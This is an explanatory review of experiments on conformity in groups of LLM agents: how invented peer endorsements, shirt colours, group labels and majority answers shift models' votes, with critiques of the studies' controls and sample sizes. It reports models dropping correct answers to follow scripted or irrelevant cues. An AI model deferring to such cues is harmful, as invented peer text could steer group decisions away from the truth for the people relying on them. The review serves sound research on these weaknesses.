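# Peer endorsement and influential-speaker cues in groups of LLM agents

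## How groups of language models decide, and what a speaker cue is

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is in a given text. Developers turn such a model into an *agent* by giving it a role, a task and access to what other agents have written. They often have several agents work on one problem, hoping that the group will catch mistakes a single model would miss.

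When agents decide as a group, each one reads the others' opinions and often some information about who holds them, such as a job title, a good record or the backing of colleagues. A *speaker cue* is text that describes the person or agent holding an opinion without changing the opinion or the reasons given for it. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that changing the speaker cue can change a model's answer even when the stated opinion stays the same. In one experiment, an invented record of colleagues siding with a speaker at past meetings made several models more likely to vote with that speaker.

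### Three ways to reach a decision

The simplest arrangement is a majority vote, in which every agent picks an option and a program counts the picks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a simulated majority vote. The instructions tell the model it is in a meeting with 19 other people who will decide a question by majority, such as whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt then gives the model a private preference, tells it what a few colleagues think, and asks for a single vote. The other 19 voters do not exist, so the experiment measures only the model's own vote, not a group result.

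A debate runs over several rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used three copies of the same model. Each copy first answered the question on its own. In every later round, it received the question, its own last response and the responses of the other two, then answered again. The majority answer after the final round was the group's decision. Most debates lasted three rounds, and some lasted twelve. Because agents can change their answers simply by reconsidering the question, the researchers also ran the same agents for the same number of rounds without the others' responses, and counted only the difference as the effect of peers.

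In the remaining format, one representative agent consults its peers and then decides alone. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the representative five peers, each of which supplied an answer and a rationale. They shuffled the opinions so that their order could not favour any peer.

How far a speaker cue's influence spreads depends on how the group decides. In a vote among twenty agents, a cue that changes one vote changes the outcome only if the count is close, but a cue that every voter reads may change many votes at once. In a debate, an agent that changes its answer because of a cue writes a new message, which the other agents read in the next round even if they never saw the cue. When a single representative decides for the group, no other votes can offset its error, so a cue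 that changes its answer also changes the group's.

### What a peer message carries

An agent's only information about its peers is in its *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, records of past discussion and the peers' messages. A human committee member could check a claim such as "agent_57 won the last two votes" against memory, but a model has only the sentence unless its developers add a way to check it. The input text is the same whether the claim is true or invented, so the model computes the same probabilities from it.

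Researchers often use scripted peers, which let them study peer influence without running other models. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, drew the names of six peers from a list and their remarks from a set of templates. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes all the peers in one line, "k of your 10 peers have already accepted this as true", and varies k from 0 to 10. Scripted peers are a fair substitute for real ones when a model reads their messages only once, but they cannot reply, so these tests leave out whatever a real exchange would add.

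A peer message can carry an answer, the reasons for it, the number of people who hold it, and a speaker cue. To measure the effect of the cue, an experimenter has to hold the other three constant. Suppose a group is choosing between two suppliers and an agent reads the message "Agent 4: Supplier B costs less over five years, so I choose B." In the table, only the words before the colon change.

| Kind of speaker cue | How the message opens |
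|---|---|
| None | Agent 4 |
| Peer endorsement | Agent 4, whom six colleagues backed at the last two meetings |
| Influential attribute | Agent 4, who wears a green shirt like the colleague everyone followed last time |
| Status | Agent 4, research director |
| Track record | Agent 4, who was right in nine of the last ten such choices |

In the row on peer endorsement, six colleagues backed Agent 4 on earlier matters, but none of them has said anything about suppliers, so supplier B still has only one supporter. The row on track record gives a success rate of nine out of ten, while the row on status gives only a job title, "research director". The shirt has no bearing on suppliers.

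Several experiments vary these parts of a message separately. Batra and colleagues reduced peer messages to the final answer in one condition, and in another removed the answer but kept the reasoning. Qu and colleagues always showed six peers, but varied how many of them committed to an answer and, in a separate test, how many had a title such as "team leader". Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, kept the asserted answer fixed and changed its source, from a bare "The answer is X" with no speaker to a panel of expert professors. They also compared one line repeated several times with the same claim from several named people, which separates the effect of repetition from that of the number of speakers.

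*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) isolates the effect of a speaker's title most cleanly. The model gives a yes-or-no answer once, and the experiment uses that same answer in separate branches. An anonymous source disagrees in one branch, and a source labelled as an expert disagrees in another. Both sources give only the opposite answer, so any difference between the two branches comes from the label. Hu and Qu's expert panel, by contrast, has its own introductory sentence, so they attribute its effect to the whole framing rather than to the word "expert" alone.

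### Conformity, from Asch's lines to BenchForm

Most of these designs are based on an experiment on students in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine young men sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line. The remaining student, who answered near the end, had to choose between what he saw and what the others said. People matching these lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Under group pressure, the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

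Asch then varied the number of people opposing the subject. Subjects erred in 3.6% of cases with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and adding more opponents had little further effect. The 31.8% is close to the 32% in his first report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951). When a single ally answered truthfully, subjects made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. When the ally joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the same level as without an ally.

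Some of Asch's subjects yielded because they concluded that the group must be right, and others because they wanted to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these two motives the names that research on language models still uses. *Normative* influence is pressure to meet others' expectations, which leads a person to go along to win acceptance or avoid ridicule. *Informational* influence is the acceptance of what others say "as evidence about reality". Deutsch and Gerard added that the two commonly occur together, which makes them hard to distinguish by behaviour alone.

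Their own experiment tried to vary only the normative influence. Students who faced the group made an average of 7.08 errors in its direction over two series of trials, while students behind partitions, who answered by pressing a button, made 5.92. The average rose to 12.47 when the experimenters gave the students behind the partitions a reason to feel like a team by promising theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Deutsch and Gerard admitted that many subjects had not grasped that they were anonymous, so the errors that remained under anonymity probably reflect some normative pressure as well as informational influence.

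Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, brought Asch's design to groups of language models with a benchmark called BenchForm. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that demand reasoning. One subject agent answers last, after six scripted peers, under five protocols:

- In *Raw* the subject answers alone, which gives the baseline.
- In *Correct Guidance* all six peers first give the right answer.
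- In *Wrong Guidance* all six give the same wrong answer.
- In *Trust* the peers are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
- In *Doubt* they are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last.

The main finding was that all eleven models tested conformed to some degree. Weng and colleagues measured how many of a model's correct answers became wrong when it answered in a group. For the largest models from each of five families, the average was 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Rates varied widely between models. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters lost 95.3% of its correct answers, while the 72-billion version lost 28.9%.

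"Conformity" is an odd word for what the Doubt figure measures, because the six peers are right in the final round and a model that errs there has wrongly distrusted them. The Trust and Doubt results do suggest that models react to how a peer answered before, even when nobody tells them whether those earlier answers were correct. Weng and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient for showing conformity, partly because real agents will not always see their colleagues' answers before giving their own. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 among the newest. Weng and colleagues varied the six peers' current and earlier answers but not who the peers were, and left speaker cues for later work.

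### Three measures

The *conformity rate* is the share of trials in which a model gives the answer its peers gave instead of the one it started with. Bito and colleagues use it for questions with no correct answer. They assign the model one of two fruits and its peers the other, ask for its vote 120 times in each condition, and repeat everything with the fruits swapped to control for any bias towards one fruit.

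Where a correct answer exists, the *harmful revision rate* is more informative. It is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. If t is the correct answer, a₀ the model's answer before it reads its peers and a₁ its answer afterwards, then

harmful revision rate = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t).

Conversely, the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. BenchForm's "conformity rate" under the three misleading protocols is effectively a harmful revision rate, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those of Bito and colleagues.

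The two revision rates can also mislead because one is a share of the answers that were initially right and the other is a share of those that were initially wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right alone. If peers spoil 10% of its right answers and repair 50% of its wrong ones, the repair rate is five times the spoiling rate, but the model loses nine right answers and gains only five. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* puts the break-even point for such a model at a repair rate nine times the spoiling rate.

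Both rates register a cue only when the answer flips. The *adoption margin* also picks up smaller movements. For a model whose own earlier answer was X and whose peer answered Y, Batra and colleagues define it as

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability that the model gives each option at the point where it is about to answer. A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a positive margin favours the peer. Because m is the logarithm of the odds, adding to m multiplies the odds. In the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, for example, changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong raised the margin by 0.56. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the odds in favour of the peer's answer grow by a factor of 1.75, and an even choice between the two answers becomes 1.75 to 1, or about 64%.

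For comparison, a peer's bare answer raised the same model's margin by 0.59 over no peer message, and a peer's reasoning with the answer deleted raised it by 1.31, enough to move an even choice from 50% to about 79%. The track record was tested in different contexts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few words about reliability can raise the margin about as much as the peer's answer does.

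Whether a shift of 0.56 changes what the model writes depends on where the model started and how its output is chosen from the probabilities. Many of these experiments use *greedy decoding*, or temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. If a model gives the peer's answer a 45% chance and its own 55%, the shift raises the peer's answer to about 59% and the model switches, but if the peer's answer starts at 30%, it rises only to about 43% and the model keeps its own. Hu and Qu point out that under greedy decoding, any change between two readings of a question comes from the inserted text and not from chance. However, repeated runs of the same prompt are also nearly identical, so 120 votes at temperature 0 carry much less information than 120 votes from different people.

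## Peer endorsement: a record of past support

*Peer endorsement* here means a record, true or invented, of colleagues' past support for an agent. The six colleagues who had sided with Agent 4 at earlier meetings supported the agent rather than a particular answer to the current question. If they had recommended supplier B themselves, another agent reading their messages would have learned something about supplier B, provided the six had looked into it.

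Most of the evidence concerns support for an answer. Several research groups have measured how a model's answer changes as more peers disagree with it, but only Bito and colleagues appear to have tested whether a record of past support for a speaker makes a model follow that speaker.

### Support for an answer

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, first tested a model with a single peer. They put 19,417 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 0. The model first answered alone, and they recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then added a line saying that "Agent A" had chosen a particular option, and asked again. They counted any change of answer as a flip, even if the new answer was not the peer's, so their flip rate is slightly broader than a conformity rate.

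The flip rate depended heavily on the probability the model already gave the peer's answer. The model flipped on 48% of questions when Agent A picked the model's own second choice, 29% when Agent A picked the option the model had rated least likely, and 3% when Agent A agreed with it. The rate also varied widely between datasets. When Agent A picked the second choice, the model flipped on 9% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions of which it got 93% right alone, and on 69% in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with no right answer. The peer's described education made less difference on average. The model flipped on 51% of questions when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high school diploma.

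In another experiment, Cho and colleagues showed the model several peers at once. Some agreed with its original answer and the rest all backed its second choice. The difference in size between the two groups best predicted whether the model would change its answer, but the strength of the relationship depended on how the peers were presented. On opinion questions, the correlation between flipping and the lead of the agreeing side was −0.56 when the prompt gave percentages, −0.33 when it listed each peer's answer on its own line, and −0.15 when each peer also gave a reason. Listing the disagreeing peers first also produced more flips, although the information was the same.

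They then combined these features in groups of five agents. On exam questions, agents flipped 63% of the time when their peers had graduate degrees and gave reasons and the disagreeing answers came first, compared with 36% when the peers had high school diplomas and gave no reasons and the agreeing answers came first. Telling the agents "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn" left the rate at 55%, the same as with no instruction. The content and order of peer messages therefore affected this model much more than direct instructions about how to treat them.

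Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how much peer disagreement it takes to change a model's answer. Their prompt stated an invented earlier answer to a yes-or-no question, gave the percentage of 10 peers who had answered the opposite, and asked for a final answer. They raised the percentage in steps of ten, used 45 questions about green energy, responsible AI and mandatory vaccination, and repeated each prompt at least 30 times at temperature 1.0. The flip rate followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply over a short range and then levelling off near 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally flipped half the time only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, tested on fewer questions, reached that rate at 40–50%.

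The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. For questions about feelings towards green energy, Gemini needed 63% disagreement to move from yes to no, but 93% to move from no to yes. For questions about values, it needed 85% to move from yes to no, but only 63% to move from no to yes.

This asymmetry also appeared in whole groups. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 agents in networks and asked whether their feeling towards green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. They started 80 agents with one answer and 20 with the other, then let the agents update in turn. When the 80 started with "no", every network reached unanimity in every run. When the 80 started with "yes" and every agent could see every other, none of the ten runs reached unanimity. The single-agent thresholds for that question probably explain the difference. An agent in the minority sees about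 80% of the others opposing it, which is more than the 55% needed to make it abandon a "yes" but less than the 95% needed to make it abandon a "no".

Support for an option can also build on itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, a 2026 study of 13 populations of agents, later agents could see how popular each option had become. In all 13 populations, under the stronger of two influence conditions, an option's share among the first 30 agents predicted its share among all later agents better than its intrinsic appeal did. The most extreme case was a population of Gemma 3 4B agents, in which an option's later share had a correlation of 0.998 with its early share and 0.118 with its intrinsic appeal.

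In all of these experiments, the peers have taken a position on the question the model has to answer, so following them may be sensible, at least if they judged independently. A history of support for a speaker on other questions is a much weaker reason to agree, which makes the experiment by Bito and colleagues interesting.

### The agent_57 experiment

Bito and colleagues based their prompts partly on those of Cho and colleagues and of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert. The setting is again the simulated majority vote among 20 people, here with a named ballot, so that everybody will see how the model voted. The rest of the prompt then runs as follows:

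1. The model receives the name agent_00.
2. It reads a history of a discussion about changing the meeting time. agent_57 speaks first and prefers Option A. Five others agree, two of them by name ("I'm with agent_57"), and Option A wins by 15 votes to 4.
3. It reads a similar history about what colour to paint a wall. agent_57 again speaks first and prefers blue, three others agree, and blue wins by 16 votes to 3.
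4. It learns that the group must now choose a fruit to display in the room, and that its own private preference is for the banana.
5. It learns that agent_57 has told the group "I prefer Apple", and it votes.

All of this history is invented. agent_00 says nothing in it, and both tallies add up to 19 votes in a group of 20, so the history doesn't show whether the model itself supported agent_57.

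The experiment has three conditions. In the endorsed condition, agent_57 recommends the apple. In the control condition, the history stays in place but the recommendation comes from somebody who does not appear in it. In the no-history condition, the two past discussions are absent. The difference between the endorsed and control conditions is the effect that Bito and colleagues attribute to peer endorsement. (A variant of the experiment dressed another speaker in agent_57's shirt colour, which is a test of shared attributes.)

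Four of the six models (gpt-4o, gpt-5.1, gemini-2.5 and llama-3.1-8b) voted with the endorsed speaker more often than with the speaker from outside the history. Llama-3.1-70b and gpt-4o-mini did not. Bito and colleagues discuss this result as a count of models and describe no significance test, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The two exceptions probably have different explanations. llama-3.1-70b had already voted with its peers 100% of the time in a plain named ballot, which Bito and colleagues equate with the no-history condition. If it was also at or near 100% with the speaker from outside the history, endorsement could have raised the rate little or not at all, and the model's result is uninformative. The result for gpt-4o-mini is harder to dismiss. That model conforms readily in other settings, including experiments by Cho and colleagues and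 by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, so it seems to respond to what peers say about a question but not to whom they supported before.

llama-3.1-8b is odd in the opposite way. It did not vote with its peers more often when the ballot was named, when the vote would count in a performance review, when it would keep working with the same colleagues, or when those colleagues had inspected the room. Yet it moved when the prompt contained agent_57's history. If endorsement worked by adding social pressure or by suggesting that the speaker knew something, one would expect this model to be among the least affected. This is a single small model, but it is a reason to look at what else the history contains.

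The no-history condition cannot resolve this question because Bito and colleagues describe it both as the endorsement prompt with the history removed and as identical to the earlier named ballot. In their example of that ballot, the agent had privately asked unnamed colleagues for their opinions, whereas agent_57 speaks to the whole group. If they reused the earlier results, the wording of the recommendation changed along with the history.

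### What else the history contains

Compared with the control speaker, agent_57 has at least four advantages: other agents approved of it, its proposals won, it spoke first, and its name is familiar from the history. The name appears there five times, twice as a speaker label and three times in other agents' remarks, while the control speaker's name does not appear. Any of these advantages could explain the extra votes.

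A model could vote for the likely winner without deferring to agent_57. In the history, the group twice followed this speaker by a wide margin, so a model guessing the result of the present vote would reasonably guess apple. If it voted for apple on that basis, it would be responding to a forecast about the other 19 voters, which is closer to the support-for-an-answer experiments than to endorsement of a speaker.

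An even simpler explanation is that the model continues a pattern. In each of the first two discussions, "agent_57: I prefer X" is followed by several expressions of agreement and then a vote for X. Language models are good at picking up a format from a couple of examples, and the third discussion begins in nearly the same way, so the model continues it with a vote for the apple. If this is right, replacing the names with arbitrary symbols would not remove the effect.

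The most useful missing control is a history in which the speaker is just as prominent but gets no support. In this history, agent_57 would speak first at both meetings and its name would occur five times, but colleagues would say "I disagree with agent_57", and its options would lose by 4 to 15 and 3 to 16. In a milder version, colleagues would mention agent_57 without taking a side. If models followed this speaker as often as the endorsed one, prominence would be enough to explain the result. If they followed it no more often than a stranger, approval or winning would have to be part of the cause.

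Separating the remaining ingredients takes further versions of the history:

| Change to the original history | What a persisting effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Colleagues oppose agent_57 by name, and its options lose | A familiar name or speaking first is enough |
| Colleagues agree with agent_57, but its options lose | Approval works without a record of winning |
| agent_57's options win, but no colleague refers to it | Winning works without stated approval |
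| agent_57 speaks last, and colleagues then praise its choice | Speaking first is unnecessary |

Existing methods are enough for this. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses a history-swap test, which swaps two sources' past records so that each has the better record in one version and the worse record in the other. The records are of reliability rather than popularity with colleagues, but the same swap would work for agent_57 and a rival who had spoken just as often.

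The results of that test also show that a model may make little use of a record it can read. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99–100% of the time, yet swapping the records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Swapping had much larger effects on other models that recognised the better record about as well. So asking a model whether agent_57 was influential would not reveal whether that influence had changed the model's vote.

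### Why 120 votes are not 120 observations

Bito and colleagues collected 120 votes in each condition. If those votes were independent, a conformity rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120)), and a 20-point gap between two conditions would be hard to attribute to chance.

But gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5 ran at temperature 0, where repeated votes on one prompt are nearly identical. Each result averages two versions of the prompt, with the fruits swapped, so it is essentially always 0%, 50% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 100% would therefore mean only that the model had changed its answer to one of the two prompts.

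The two Llama models ran at temperature 0.1, which adds less variety than one might think. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a choice between two options, where the preferred one has probability p at temperature 1, its probability becomes

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 0.1, a 55% preference becomes 88% and a 60% preference becomes 98%. At 70%, the other option is almost never chosen. Repeated votes therefore mostly show which option was ahead, and each additional vote adds little information. The researchers could not set a temperature for gpt-5.1, so its votes may have varied more, but they still came from the same pair of prompts.

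Statisticians estimate the loss from this kind of repetition with an effective sample size,

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of votes, m the number cast on each prompt and ρ the correlation between votes on the same prompt. With two prompts and 120 votes on each, N is 240. If repeated votes are identical, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 2. Even if ρ were only 0.5, it would be about 4.

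At temperature 0, a changed vote almost certainly comes from the changed text, so the result is still not random noise. But a single question about fruit could easily be unusual, and the same thing might not happen with another agenda, other names or a differently worded history. This is a good reason for caution because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found large differences between questions on a single topic. Gemini changed a "no" about feelings towards green energy to a "yes" only when 95% of its peers disagreed if the question referred to financial benefits, but 72% was enough if it referred to benefits for the nation.

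The agreement between models doesn't add much evidence either. If each of six models were equally likely to rise or fall for reasons unrelated to endorsement, at least four would rise about 34% of the time. If the two exceptions did not move and are excluded, the other four would all rise by chance about 6% of the time. These rough figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the models share much of their training data and all read the same pair of prompts.

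Repeating a prompt is appropriate when the aim is to learn how a model responds to that prompt. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often a model chooses to reshare a post when told that m of the k peers it follows support the post. It makes 200 calls for each pair of m and k at temperature 0.3 and reports a standard error of at most 0.035. That is the right error to report because the simulations use exactly the same prompt. A claim about peer endorsement in general needs many prompts. A hundred different decisions, each with its own names and history and each asked once per condition, would test such a claim better than thousands of votes on the apple and the banana. No such replication of the agent_57 experiment appears to exist yet.

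### Follower counts and fame

The closest related experiments give the speaker a visible measure of popularity instead of a history of meetings. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. The two values were equally plausible, so the model could only use the source to choose between them.

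They first recorded the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to two sources and measured how the probabilities changed. In one test the sources were social media users, one with fewer than 100 followers and the other with 1,000 to 999,999. In another they were newspapers, one with a small circulation and the other with a large one. All 13 models shifted towards the more popular source.

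Schuster and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the agent_57 experiment lacks. To test whether the models favoured the larger number simply because it was large, they kept the numbers but relabelled them "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. This is good evidence that the models responded to popularity itself, at least when they had to choose between two conflicting claims and could not reason before answering. The experiment covers thousands of fact pairs, each in both orders, so the result does not depend on a single question.

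Another of their tests gives some reason to think that agent_57's five mentions could have an effect of their own. A government agency supplied one value and a social media user the other, and the models generally favoured the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, every model switched to the user's value, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users each supplied a table with that value, the shift was 34 points. But when a single table listed both users as joint sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the claim, and adding a second supporter made little difference. The parallel is not exact, because the test repeated a claim and the agent_57 history repeats a name. Still, researchers who compare a name mentioned five times with one never mentioned should rule out repetition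 before attributing an effect to approval.

Popularity had only a small effect in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), where the correlation between a source's popularity and how far models moved towards its claim was 0.07. The correlation for reliability was even smaller, at 0.03. The weak preference for popular sources is therefore not very reassuring, because models that barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones have little to counteract it.

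*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the effects of a source's fame and a message's position. Agents in a simulated social network engaged slightly more with a news item when it came from a celebrity than when it came from a news organisation, mainly by reposting it and following the account. Moving news to the top of the feed instead produced 4.67 times as much engagement as the celebrity version. Celebrities and news organisations differ in more than popularity, so this is not a clean test of endorsement, but it suggests that a message's position can matter far more than its source. The model reads agent_57's recommendation last, just before it votes. The control speaker's recommendation is in the same position, so position cannot explain the difference between the two conditions, but it may make both speakers more persuasive than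 they would be in the middle of a long discussion.

In all of these experiments, the experimenters supply the popularity themselves, as a number, a famous name or an invented history. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes a more natural setup for such simulations. It replaces a prompt that listed other agents' answers with one where the agent meets those opinions in previous conversations. It also replaces a display of each user's number of connections with the agent's own impressions of the people it has met. A similar test of peer endorsement would let twenty agents actually hold the first two meetings, see whether any of them gains a following, and count how many of the others vote with that agent at the third.

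## Influence through a shared attribute or a shared group

A speaker can also gain influence through a connection to someone else. It may share a visible feature, like the green shirt in the supplier example, with a colleague whom everyone followed. It may belong to the same group as the agent reading its message. The connection is closest when the prompt presents the speaker's words as that agent's own earlier opinion.

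Unlike shirt colour, group membership could be relevant to the choice of supplier if one group knows more about suppliers, so experimenters often use meaningless groups. The evidence for shared attributes comes from a single small experiment and is much weaker than the evidence for groups and for the reader's own text.

### How an irrelevant feature gains status

Ridgeway, an American sociologist, developed *status construction theory* to explain how people come to defer to others because of a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Status in this theory is broader than a job title. Markus and Ridgeway (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, describe it as a form of inequality based on esteem, respect and honour. A status belief is a belief that one type of person is more worthy and competent than another. People can form such a belief about a difference that meant nothing to them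 at first:

1. People who differ in some visible feature meet to work on a shared task.
2. Those on one side of the difference have another advantage, such as higher pay, which helps them lead the discussion.
3. The participants see that people with the feature lead and the others follow, and they infer that the feature goes with competence.
4. They carry this belief into their next meeting and defer to strangers who have the feature. Others see them do it and learn the belief in turn.

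In an experiment in *Consensus and the Creation of Status Beliefs* (Ridgeway and Correll, 2006), participants formed strong status beliefs when everybody appeared to accept that one kind of person had more influence than the other. The beliefs were significantly weaker when somebody slightly challenged this ranking.

Status beliefs differ from loyalty to one's own group because the people they disadvantage also accept them. If green shirts acquire status in an office, people in yellow shirts also defer to people in green, whereas with group loyalty they would follow others in yellow.

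### The green shirt

Bito and colleagues cite this theory as background for their second test of speaker cues, which builds on the invented history of support for agent_57. The prompt now adds a note that agent_57 and agent_74 wore green shirts at the two past meetings and agent_33 wore a yellow one. After the history, a new speaker, agent_38, tells the group "I prefer Apple", while the model's private preference is again for the banana. agent_38 wears green in one condition and yellow in the other.

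This comparison is better controlled than the one for endorsement, where the speaker's name changed between conditions. Here, only the colour of the speaker's shirt changes.

Three of the six models voted with agent_38 more often when it wore green, and one did so more often when it wore yellow. The other two never voted with it in either condition. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that these results are less clear than those for endorsement but suggest that an irrelevant attribute may become a status that signals influence.

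The number of models that favoured green is weak evidence for this. If each of the four models that moved had been equally likely to move either way, at least three would have favoured green 31% of the time. The two models that never followed agent_38 are uninformative, because a shift too small to change their answers would not appear in their votes. The votes also come from many near-identical repetitions of very few prompts, which was a weakness of the endorsement test too.

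A more basic problem with the prompt that Bito and colleagues print is that the two colours differ in more than their connection to agent_57. Two people wear green and one wears yellow, so by the time agent_38 appears, the prompt has mentioned a green shirt twice and a yellow shirt once. Both people in green also take part in the discussions, whereas agent_33, in yellow, never speaks in the part shown. A model might therefore follow the green shirt because the phrase is more familiar, or because the people wearing green took part.

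Even if the green shirt has an effect, status construction theory probably doesn't explain it. agent_74 also wears green, and its only contribution is "I'm with agent_57", so one leader and one follower wear green. Nobody in yellow defers to anybody in green, so the history lacks the kind of encounter between two groups that, according to the theory, produces the belief.

Bananas are yellow and many apples are green, so the words "green shirt" could also make a model slightly more likely to write "Apple" for reasons unrelated to agent_57. Swapping the fruits reverses this bias, but the biases in the two prompts may not cancel out when a model gives nearly the same vote every time.

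A fairer test would put equal numbers of people in each colour, have all of them speak, and make agent_57 wear yellow in half of the histories. Experimenters could test the theory itself by having people in yellow follow the leader in green in one version and challenge that leader in another. If models form something like a status belief, the challenge should weaken the effect of shirt colour, as it did for Ridgeway and Correll's participants.

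The prompt doesn't say what agent_00 is wearing, and adding that would also help. If the model wears yellow and still follows green shirts, its behaviour resembles a status belief. If it follows yellow shirts, it is favouring its own group, and there is far better evidence for that behaviour in models.

### In-groups and out-groups

Psychologists call the group a person belongs to the *in-group* and any other group an *out-group*. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, used a version of Asch's line experiment to study how this difference affects conformity. According to the teaching summary *Abrams et al (1990)*, the experimenters' accomplices posed either as psychology students, the subjects' in-group, or as students of ancient history, the out-group.

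Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, report that subjects in the 1990 experiment who answered in public went along with a wrong majority 58% of the time when it was their in-group and 8% of the time when it was an out-group. They compare both rates with a baseline of 32% when no groups were involved. They also quote 32% for Asch's 1951 experiment, so the baseline may come from Asch and not from a control group in the 1990 experiment.

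Soffer and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, drawn with rows of equals signs, as well as science questions and logic puzzles. Each trial had two steps:

1. The model answered a question alone. If it was wrong, the trial did not count.
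2. In a fresh context, the model saw the same question with the answers of seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. It then answered with a letter only.

The conformity rate is the share of counted trials in which the model switched to the peers' wrong answer. It is similar to a harmful revision rate but excludes switches to other wrong answers.

To create groups, Soffer and colleagues added one statement about membership to the model's instructions and a label in brackets after each peer's name. They used three groupings. The first had no meaning. The model read "You have been assigned to Group Blue", and its peers belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. The second separated AI assistants from human participants, and the third separated the model's own family from GPT models. In the second and third, the instructions always stated the model's true identity,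 so it did not have to play a role.

| Type of group | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The conformity rate was 13.3% when no groups were mentioned. On average, an in-group label raised it by about 3.5 percentage points and an out-group label lowered it by 5.6. The meaningless division into blue and green produced the largest drop, 9.1 points.

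The increase above the 13.3% baseline is the less certain of the two findings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 6.3 points, and Soffer and colleagues did not correct their tests for multiple comparisons. The baseline also depends heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without it, the baseline would be about 10.8%. Llama-3.2-3B conformed less under every kind of group label, including its own group's, so including this model makes the in-group effect look smaller and probably makes the out-group effect look larger.

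Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem. Both prompts contain the statement about membership and seven labelled peers, and they differ only in which group the labels name. The average gap is 9.1 points (confidence interval 6.7 to 11.5). The gap is clear for all three kinds of group and is smallest between AI and human peers, at 5.6 points.

Soffer and colleagues also assigned the models to Group Green instead of Group Blue, a control that the shirt experiment lacks. No rate changed by more than 0.6 points, so the colour itself makes almost no difference, and the effect depends on whether the peer's colour matches the model's.

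The gap is hard to explain as a sensible judgement about who is likely to be right. The colours blue and green carry no information about accuracy, and although family names carry some, they should often have the opposite effect. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a GPT model is probably a more reliable source of answers to science questions than another small Llama. Yet on average the models followed GPT majorities less than half as often as majorities from their own family.

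Human majorities are the exception to the out-group discount, since 11.8% is not significantly below the baseline. Soffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training may have taught models to take human input seriously, which would offset the discount. Models may also assume that the unlabelled "participants" in the baseline are human, so the label "human participant" changes little. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because the prompt describes a study and most study participants are people. A baseline stating that the other participants could be either people or AI systems would help distinguish the two explanations.

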